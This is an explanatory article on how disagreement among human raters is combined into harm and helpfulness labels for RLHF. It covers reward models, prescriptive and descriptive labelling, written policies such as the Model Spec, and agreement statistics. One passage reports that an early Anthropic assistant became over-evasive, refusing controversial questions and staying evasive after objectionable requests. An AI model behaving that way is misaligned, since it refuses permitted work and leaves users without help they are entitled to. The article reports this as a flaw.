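# Annotator disagreement about harm and helpfulness, and how labels aggregate it

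## How human judgements become harm and helpfulness labels

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, that its developer has trained further to give useful and safe answers. Much of this further training relies on people paid to judge which of the model's answers are helpful and which are harmful. Developers also use these judgements to test the model. These people often disagree, sometimes because one has misread the question or the instructions are vague, but often because they hold different views about what an assistant ought to write. Training usually needs one record for each question, so somebody has to decide how to combine conflicting judgements into one, and the assistant's behaviour depends in part on that decision.

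The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides into four steps. First, people rank possible outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people ranked the same outputs, the developer aggregates their rankings. Third, the developer uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, the developer trains the assistant so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the same human choices. Companies still pay workers to make these choices. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" and safety evaluation among the tasks the company gives to paid workers.

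### One request and ten raters

Suppose a user tells an assistant that his best friend is deaf and constantly jokes about it, and asks for some deaf jokes for a speech at the friend's wedding. The model drafts two responses. Response A is five teasing jokes about deafness. In response B, the model declines to joke about deafness and offers jokes about the friendship instead. The developer sends both to raters, the people who judge the model's output (many papers call them annotators, labellers or crowdworkers). Each thing they judge, here the pair of responses, is called an item.

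A rating is one rater's judgement of one item, such as marking a response harmful or harmless, or scoring its quality from 1 to 7. For training, developers mostly ask for a preference comparison, in which the rater says which of two responses is better, or which is more harmful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They found that in some tasks people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had each rater rank four to nine responses at once, then split each ranking into pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

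Labels depend heavily on what the developer asks raters to prioritize. A rater may well think Response A is both more helpful and more harmful than Response B. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater following these instructions could therefore have chosen A for the training data and B in the evaluation.

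Suppose ten raters judge only which of two responses, A or B, is better. Six prefer A and four prefer B, including both deaf raters. The developer now needs to combine the ratings into a label, which is the value the dataset records for the item.

| Way of combining | Working | What the dataset records |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 raters for A, 4 for B | A |
| Expert decision | A specialist reads the pair and, let us say, chooses B | B |
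| Extra weight (each deaf rater counts three times) | 6 for A; 2 + (2 × 3) = 8 for B | B |
| Kept distribution | 6 of 10 for A, 4 of 10 for B | 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B |

If the developer treats the specialist's answer as correct, it is a gold label. The ten ratings don't affect it, and the developer can also use it to check the raters. The weight of three is arbitrary, and a weight of two would have produced a 6 to 6 tie. The shares in the last row form a label distribution, sometimes called a soft label. They preserve the 6 to 4 split but don't show that the two deaf raters agreed. To preserve that too, the developer would have to store each rating with some information about the person who gave it.

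How to record ratings depends on what the developer wants from the raters. In Coyne's analysis, raters who try to answer as the designers would are all aiming for the same answer, so the developer can treat their disagreement as noise and often record a single answer. If the developer wants to learn what a community finds acceptable, the split among raters is the thing to measure, and Coyne recommends recording the share who gave each answer.

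### From labels to scores

To get from labels to scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.60 when A's score is higher by 0.41, and 0.90 when it is higher by 2.2. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

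Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the dataset. When the label is simply "A", as with a majority vote, training minimises −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to A. This quantity keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, so training widens the gap as far as the rest of the data allow, although the effect weakens as the gap grows. The expert's label has an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. With the label distribution, training minimises −0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P), which is smallest at exactly P = 0.6, where A's score is 0.41 above B's.

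Christiano and colleagues stored each comparison as a distribution over the two options, so their data could already record shares. They entered ties as half and half and left out pairs that the rater could not compare. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 0.95, however large the gap in reward. Entering the ten ratings of the wedding jokes as ten separate comparisons would have the same effect as entering the distribution, because six favour one option and four the other. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that in reward modelling a given response normally enters a single comparison. The reward model can then learn about a split only indirectly, from raters' choices on similar items.

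Sun and colleagues also describe what a developer assumes about raters by using the formula. Each response has one fixed true score for its prompt. Each rater perceives that score plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks higher. The difference between a rater's two biases is drawn at random from the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every rater, independently for each item. On these assumptions, a 6 to 4 split means that A is slightly better and that four raters' biases happened to outweigh the difference. The assumptions also imply that both deaf raters chose B by coincidence, and that they are no more likely to agree about the next joke on deafness than any other two raters.

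Real raters break these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of preference learning, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when a pool contains different types of rater, choices between pairs cannot reveal the mix of types, so the developer needs rankings of three or more responses. A 60% share for A may mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that six raters in ten would always choose it and four never would. The formula gives both pools the same gap of 0.41.

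The survey also notes that human preferences can form a cycle, and a group's preferences can do this even when each member's are consistent. Suppose a Response C offers one timid joke. One rater likes jokes and ranks the responses A, C, B. Another wants caution without a flat refusal and ranks them C, B, A. A third would prefer no deaf jokes, but thinks any the assistant does tell should be good, and ranks them B, A, C. Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so giving each response a single score cannot reproduce all three majority preferences.

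Once the reward model exists, the raters play no further part. For the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The assistant wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and a training algorithm adjusted the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Because this training favours higher-scoring responses, even a lead of 0.41 pushes the assistant towards telling the jokes.

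### The procedure of Bai and colleagues

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the earliest datasets of its kind, collected at Anthropic, and shows how much a developer decides before training begins. A rater wrote a message to the model, which returned two responses. The rater chose one, and the conversation continued from there, typically for about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, raters asked for help with any task that text could handle and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model, for instance into helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. The dataset has about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmfulness. Bai and colleagues kept the two kinds apart because the two aims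 often conflict, and reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

The person who made the request also judged the answers, and the label reflected only their choice. An advantage is that the requester is more likely to know what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues, whose raters mostly judged responses to other people's prompts, concede that a rater may misjudge what the user wanted.

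Raters used a scale to show how strongly they preferred one of two responses, and the instructions asked them to click near the middle when the two were equally good or equally bad. Bai and colleagues then dropped every comparison at the weakest setting and treated the rest as binary, giving them equal weight regardless of how strong the preference was.

Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They did not select raters by agreement, and when they checked afterwards, they found poor agreement between the raters and themselves. Instead they looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller dataset with closer checks. But the wisdom of a crowd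 usually comes from many people answering the same question. Here only one person answered each question, so any pooling of opinion had to happen inside the reward model, across different conversations and among a fairly small group of people.

Bai and colleagues compared the formula's probabilities with raters' choices. The two matched closely on helpfulness data, but the reward model was slightly under-confident on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. For example, when two responses' scores differed by 0.41, raters chose the higher-scoring one about 60% of the time. Because only one person rated each pair, that figure is equally consistent with hesitant raters and with confident raters who disagreed with each other.

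### Where disagreement drops out

When only one rater labels each item, any disagreement goes unrecorded. This is also the cheapest approach, and Ouyang and colleagues say that a single contractor labelled most of their comparisons for cost reasons. If the developer had sent the wedding jokes to just one of the ten raters, picked at random, the label would have been A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and either label would have looked the same as a unanimous one. Rankings add to the problem because a rater who orders nine responses produces 36 comparisons that all reflect one person's opinions.

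Developers also discard weak preferences. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, although their interface encouraged raters to use them. Raters felt unsure about these items, which must include many borderline requests. However, the filter does not remove comparisons on which raters strongly disagree. If six people strongly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, whichever one rates the comparison will record a strong preference, and it will stay in the dataset as a clear case.

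Some developers also screen the raters. Ouyang and colleagues chose their team of about 40 partly by how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. This removes careless people, but also careful people who consistently see things differently from the researchers, and the final dataset has no record that they applied. Bai and colleagues had a practical reason to distrust agreement scores. When their raters reviewed one another's conversations, those who often took up difficult topics tended to score lower, because the choice between responses was harder.

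A developer can collect several ratings and still lose the disagreement by filtering them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which three to five raters compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings closest to one another, then averaged and rounded them. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, the last two are dropped, the rest average −1.67, and the label becomes −2. That label clearly favours the first response and doesn't show that two raters preferred the second. If the three closest ratings lay more than two points apart, Wang and colleagues removed the item, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. They published items that averaged out to zero but did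 not train the reward model on them. They had also filtered out prompts and responses containing bias or stereotypes before rating began, so some contentious items may never have reached the raters.

Finally, a developer may hold all the ratings but publish only the result. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail: a single label for each item, the share of raters who chose each option, every rater's individual ratings without names, and individual ratings together with information about the raters. The single label was the most common when they wrote. In a collection of short texts that 82 raters had marked for emotions, they found that the majority label for disgust had very low agreement with the ratings of 27 raters. Anyone who receives only the majority labels cannot find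 this out or combine the ratings in another way.

Some preference datasets preserve more detail about individual judgements. MultiPref, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses, has four ratings for every pair and records whether each rater found the preferred response slightly or significantly better. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) asks more developers to release individual ratings, comparing this to courts, which decide cases by majority vote but still record dissenting opinions. It also warns that a choice between two responses leaves out a lot, even when every rater's choice is public. A rater who prefers B to A may think both are fine, or that both are harmful and B slightly less so.

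## Choosing between a written policy and the raters' own judgement

Before sending the wedding jokes to ten raters, the developer has to decide what to ask them. It could write a rule, such as one against demeaning people for a disability, and ask whether Response A breaks it. Or it could ask each rater whether they personally find Response A harmful. The same rater might find the jokes harmless but still conclude that they break the rule.

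Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches prescriptive and descriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labelling, the dataset's creators write guidelines that express one belief about the right answer, and raters apply them whether or not they agree. In descriptive labelling, the creators encourage raters to give their own views, so the dataset works like a very detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues don't think either is better in general. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. The developer of an AI assistant may want both, because labels made under a policy can train the assistant to follow it but don't show whether users like the result.

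### The experiment of Röttger and colleagues

To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through a crowdwork site and randomly split them into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
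| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The prescriptive instructions raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78.

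The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. Its members agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. People given only a short definition seem to fall back on their own views. The prescriptive group's prompt also asked raters to set their personal feelings aside, which may account for part of its higher agreement.

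The agreement figures would probably be higher on ordinary posts, because Röttger and colleagues picked only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They also balanced each group by gender in the hope of producing more disagreement. All three groups saw the same posts, so the comparison between them still holds. A kappa of 0.78 shows that raters can apply a detailed policy fairly consistently, but not that the policy is a good account of hate speech, since twenty people can also apply a bad rule consistently.

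### What a disagreement means

Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under a written policy as a call to action, because either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Suppose the ten raters split 6 to 4 on whether Response A demeans deaf people. Perhaps four of them overlooked that the jokes were for a friend's wedding, in which case the developer corrects their labels or trains them better. Or perhaps the rule doesn't cover affectionate teasing, so the developer adds a sentence about it and collects the ratings again. The cause is easier to find if raters note which guideline they relied on for each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* recommends. Most projects don't ask for this, so they have no record of which guideline led to each label.

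Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found both rater error and unclear policy in DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that a large pool of people rated for safety. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies, but some mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the reply was harmless. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without objecting to a harmful remark. The experts who set the gold labels counted such replies as safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject is enough, so this disagreement points to a gap in the policy.

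Oesterling and colleagues add a third cause of disagreement, that raters hold different values, and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from an unclear policy. Clarifying a policy usually requires choosing between values. If the developer adds a sentence permitting affectionate teasing, it sides with the six raters against the four, even if it means only to tidy the wording.

When raters give their own judgement, the 6 to 4 split is part of the result, and the developer has no reason to resolve it. But raters still misread questions and click the wrong button, and without a gold label their mistakes look just like unusual opinions. For the same reason, Röttger and colleagues argue that a low kappa in such descriptive data shows at most that the task is subjective, not that the raters were careless. As in a survey, the developer also has to decide whose beliefs to represent and then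 recruit dozens or even hundreds of those people for each item.

### When a project mixes the two

Röttger and colleagues wrote that most projects in language research had never chosen between the approaches and had ended up in an "undesirable middle ground". If some of the ten raters apply a vague policy and others go by their feelings, a 6 to 4 split could mean that the policy needs work, that people disagree about deaf jokes, or that the raters were answering different questions. The developer can't tell which, so it doesn't know whether to rewrite the policy or record the split. An assistant trained on these labels will learn an unplanned mixture of the policy and the raters' opinions.

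A related mistake is to collect answers to one question and use them as answers to another. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes of conduct for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For every code, 20 people judged whether each of 2,000 items broke it. Another 20, who never saw the code, judged only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any item with at least one banned feature as a violation.

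Asking people factual questions produced more violations than asking them to judge the rule itself in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual answers also found more violations than people who judged the rule itself. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for these reports of features, whereas Röttger and colleagues use it for raters' opinions. A developer who follows a written policy can therefore still end up with too many violation labels if they break the policy into a checklist of factual questions. The effect was weakest for online comments, which are the closest of the four to an assistant's responses. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different labels under the two methods, compared with 37.8% of meals.

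You can usually tell from a dataset's documentation which approach its creators took. Röttger and colleagues went through the documentation of eleven English-language datasets of hate speech and abuse and found two that fitted neither approach. For one, Talat and Hovy gave raters eleven detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and raters had to decide for themselves which hashtags were problematic. For the other, Davidson and colleagues gave raters a brief definition of hate speech that depended partly on the writer's perceived intent. The 200 posts in the experiment came from this second dataset, and the definition helps explain why its raters had disagreed.

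The exact question put to raters is the most useful clue to which approach a dataset used. Wording such as "do you personally feel" points to descriptive labelling, and a long set of criteria with examples points to prescriptive labelling. Undefined words like "offensive" inside a policy suggest a mixture. The handling of disagreements is another clue. In the two most prescriptive datasets on the list, experts settled them, whereas a descriptive dataset should preserve them. If raters were asked for personal opinions but only one label per item was published, a reader should treat that label as a summary of opinions that doesn't show how many raters disagreed. Some datasets give little information about their approach. Oesterling and colleagues note that BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two widely used safety datasets, supply labels of safe or unsafe without detailed guidelines.

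### From raters' intuitions to written rules

Anthropic's early preference data falls between the approaches. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, which is close to a descriptive approach, but with one rater per item the data can't show how opinion divides. The researchers did give one firm rule, that "lying isn't helpful", but they didn't expect raters to check facts, and raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. When the researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Without a written standard, it is impossible to say how much of the 37% disagreement was error.

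Leaving harm to the raters' intuition also made the assistant more evasive than the researchers wanted. Raters tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests, and the trained assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. This evasiveness came from the raters' choices, not a written rule, and the researchers discovered it only in the finished assistant.

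Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to work out afterwards which principles the raters had followed. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had the language model GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better fitted each principle. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, the human label still went to the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14% to 20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

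Buyl and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, so the figures combine careless ratings, different values and the model's mistakes. Still, the figures show that someone who knew a sensible list of principles would often have guessed the label wrongly.

Laboratories now put much more of their policy in writing. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave, and uses it in training and testing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A response that starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. A rater using their own judgement might easily prefer that response, but under the Spec that preference is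 an error. OpenAI says it wants one reader to be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking the rules, which amounts to asking for the high agreement of the prescriptive group.

### When a model applies the rules

A written policy also lets a developer use a model for the labelling. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this for harmlessness, using a short list of principles called a constitution. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers, and had it criticise and rewrite its responses using principles drawn at random from the list. They then trained a model on the rewritten responses. This model produced pairs of new responses, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which response in each pair better fitted a principle. The researchers combined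 these answers, as harmlessness labels, with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model, which they used to train the assistant.

Human judgement still entered at several points. The researchers wrote the principles, in what they describe as a "fairly ad hoc" way. Crowdworkers had written many of the provocative requests, supplied the helpfulness labels and compared the finished assistants. They preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human harm labels. But the researchers had told them to choose the less evasive response when two were equally harmless, so the test partly measured how well the assistants avoided evasiveness, which the earlier raters had rewarded.

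The random draw also affected how the model settled conflicts between principles. If one principle favours the wedding jokes because the user asked for them, and another favours declining because the jokes mock a disability, the label depends on which principle is drawn. Over many similar pairs the labels would split, much as they do when one randomly chosen rater labels each item.

In OpenAI's more recent tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, people do more of the checking. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts, each with a rubric, a short note on what counts as compliance. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so only a single haiku complies. A model grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.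 A response with scores of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 therefore counts as compliant, although two of the five scores were below 6.

In Guo and Wolfe's work, researchers reviewed every prompt and rubric, and people labelled sample responses to check the model's grading. When the grade and the human label differed, the team looked for a mistake in the rubric, the model's reading of it, or the human label. Röttger and colleagues likewise recommend treating disagreement in prescriptive work as an error to be traced.

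More recently, some written rules have become broader. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which it uses to rank responses in training, moved from rigid rules towards principles. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) notes that the constitution still keeps some absolute bans, such as on help with biological weapons. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company argued that models will cope better with new situations if they understand the reasons for a rule. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version also drops most of the rules on style, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

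Broad principles leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves (2026)* points out that "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't settle which should give way in a borderline case. This is true for models as well as people. The people in Röttger's control group used their own views to interpret a one-sentence definition. A model has to use what it absorbed in training, which may include the preferences of earlier raters, and different models don't always give the same response the same label.

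### Disagreement among a policy's authors

One objection to written policies is that they hide disagreement by moving it to an earlier stage. Suppose six of a company's ten policy staff want the assistant to tell the wedding jokes and four don't. They adopt a rule that permits affectionate teasing, and the raters apply it correctly, so every label is A even though the policy staff are split just as the ten raters were. Röttger and colleagues warn that a policy may ignore minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

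Defenders of written policies reply that a developer can't avoid making these choices. Bai and colleagues argue in *Constitutional AI* that some set of principles always governs an assistant, even if those principles stay hidden. Developers often keep their preference labels private, and even when they release tens of thousands of them, nobody can read them all and summarize their combined effect. People can read a list of principles in a few minutes and object to a specific one. OpenAI wants its Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them", and reports that its staff often reached real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely.

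Outsiders do criticise published policies. Within five days of OpenAI publishing the October version of its Model Spec, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had compared it with the previous one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach readers what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Such a specific complaint would be hard to make about 44,000 comparisons that raters labelled by intuition.

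The reply is weaker where a company keeps part of its policy private, and OpenAI says the Spec doesn't cover every internal policy distinction. OpenAI's staff also approve the final text, so the public can object but has no vote. A published rule doesn't show how many of the people who wrote it opposed it, so a company would have to publish their dissent as well to answer the objection fully.

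## Measuring agreement, and the figures from preference datasets

Whether raters apply a written policy or give their own views, the developer usually wants a figure for how often they agree. That figure depends heavily on which statistic the developer chose, which people it compared and which items they rated, though readers tend to treat it as a grade for the data.

### Four ways to measure agreement

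The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same rating. For larger groups, researchers usually report the share of all possible pairs of raters who agree. The ten raters who split 6 to 4 over the wedding jokes form 45 pairs. The six who preferred A make 15 matching pairs and the four who preferred B make 6, so 21 of the 45 pairs agree, or 47%.

Some agreement would occur even if nobody read the items. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B agree half the time, and two who pick at random among three options agree a third of the time. To allow for this, researchers often use a chance-corrected score:

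score = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The score has the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa values in Röttger's hate speech experiment, and it falls below 0 when raters agree less often than expected by chance. The statistics below differ mainly in how they estimate p_e, which statisticians disagree about.

Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own habits. If one rater marks a share p₁ of responses unsafe and the other marks a share p₂, then

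p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label at their usual rate. Fleiss' kappa applies much the same idea to larger groups of annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement you would expect after shuffling all the ratings among the items. Researchers like it because it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, they can square the distance between two ratings, so that 6 against 7 counts as 1 and 1 against 7 counts as 36. For two raters who use two categories at similar rates, alpha and kappa are almost the same.

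Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a fourth statistic, AC1. It uses the same formula for the score but a different estimate of chance:

p_e = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. Gwet assumes that raters know the answer for some items and guess on the rest, so they can agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing. With two options, a guess produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they spread their ratings, using 4p(1 − p). This equals 1 when raters mark half the items unsafe, and approaches 0 when they give nearly every item the same mark. Half of 4p(1 − p) gives the formula above. A related statistic, AC2, gives partial credit for near misses on a scale.

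### When harm is rare

Kappa and AC1 can differ greatly when most responses are safe, as they are with a well-behaved assistant. Suppose two raters check the same 1,000 responses and each marks 50 of them (5%) as unsafe. They agree that 20 are unsafe and 920 are safe, and disagree on the other 60, so their raw agreement is 94%.

For kappa, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and the score is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the score is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

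The whole gap comes from the difference between the two estimates of chance agreement. Two people who each flagged a random 5% of responses would agree on 90.5% of all responses, because they would both leave most of them unflagged. Compared with that, 94% is a small improvement. Gwet assumes that such lopsided ratings are a sign that the raters were mostly sure of their answers, so very little of their agreement was luck. The next table keeps raw agreement at 94% and varies only how often the raters mark a response unsafe.

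| Share each rater marks unsafe | Responses both mark unsafe, out of 1,000 | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 170 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 470 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Gwet designed AC1 for cases like the one in the top row. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters gave the same classification to 118 of 125 people, yet a statistic closely related to kappa was −0.03. Gwet argues that the usual estimates of chance agreement fail when nearly every item belongs to one category. This seems right as far as it goes, since raters who correctly recognise 920 harmless responses are not guessing.

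But AC1 is poorly suited to safety work because it can be high even when raters disagree about which responses are unsafe. In the top row, the raters never agree on an unsafe response, yet AC1 is at its highest. Two people who each flagged a random 5% of responses without reading them would have an AC1 of about 0.90 and a kappa of 0. An AC1 of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence that raters can recognise harm. If the developer wants to find unsafe responses, a more useful measure is how often the other rater also flags a response that one rater flagged. In the example, this happens for 20 of each rater's 50 flags, or 40%.

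Researchers often translate agreement scores into words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, applying the scale to AC1 is also a mistake, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial".

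The problem mostly disappears when raters choose between two responses. If they pick the first response about as often as the second, chance agreement is 0.5 under both methods, and kappa and AC1 both equal 2p_a − 1.

### Percentages from the early projects

The first large preference projects mostly published raw agreement percentages. Stiennon et al. (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked raters which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Ouyang et al. and Bai et al. had raters compare an assistant's responses. Dai, Pan et al. (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, and also collected a single overall preference to compare the two methods. The last column below gives 2p_a − 1, assuming raters had two options and used them equally often.

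| Work | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
| | Raters with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced the training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
| | Held-out raters, who produced none of it | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |
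| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with raters | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Dai and colleagues | Raters, on helpfulness | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| | Raters, on safety | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| | Raters, on one overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |

Stiennon's raters agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance. The raters had also been trained to judge as the researchers did. During a paid trial they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and the team kept only those who passed a minimum level of agreement. The 77% agreement between raters and researchers therefore partly measures how well the training worked. Stiennon and colleagues also left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removes many of the hard cases.

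Agreement also depended on which summaries the raters saw. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, but their judgements were no longer independent. In an earlier summarisation project by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers agreed only 60% of the time, according to *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023).

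Ouyang and colleagues described their agreement as quite high for such a complex task, and compared it with the 73% agreement among Stiennon's researchers. More surprisingly, the held-out raters, who had taken no screening test, agreed with each other more than the screened raters did. Screening for agreement with the researchers evidently did not make raters agree more with one another.

Bai and colleagues based their 63% agreement figure on about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is around five percentage points either way. They also suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more than the raters did, even though its training data came from raters. One likely reason is that it learned from thousands of choices, so one person's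 mistakes had little effect on it.

Dai's comparison used the same responses and changed only the question. Asking for one overall preference, rather than asking about help and harm separately, lowered agreement between raters by five to seven points. The research team checked 10% of the work and approved at least 90% of it when the questions were separate, but less than 80% when raters gave an overall preference. This makes sense for a request such as how to become a serial killer, where the more helpful response is the more harmful one. To give an overall preference, raters have to decide how much harm outweighs how much help, and they will decide differently. When the questions are separate, Dai's method leaves that decision to the developer, who sets a limit on harm during training.

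Higher agreement does not necessarily make better training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not help the reward model, and that dropping the comparisons raters felt unsure about made it worse.

### Scores from rating scales

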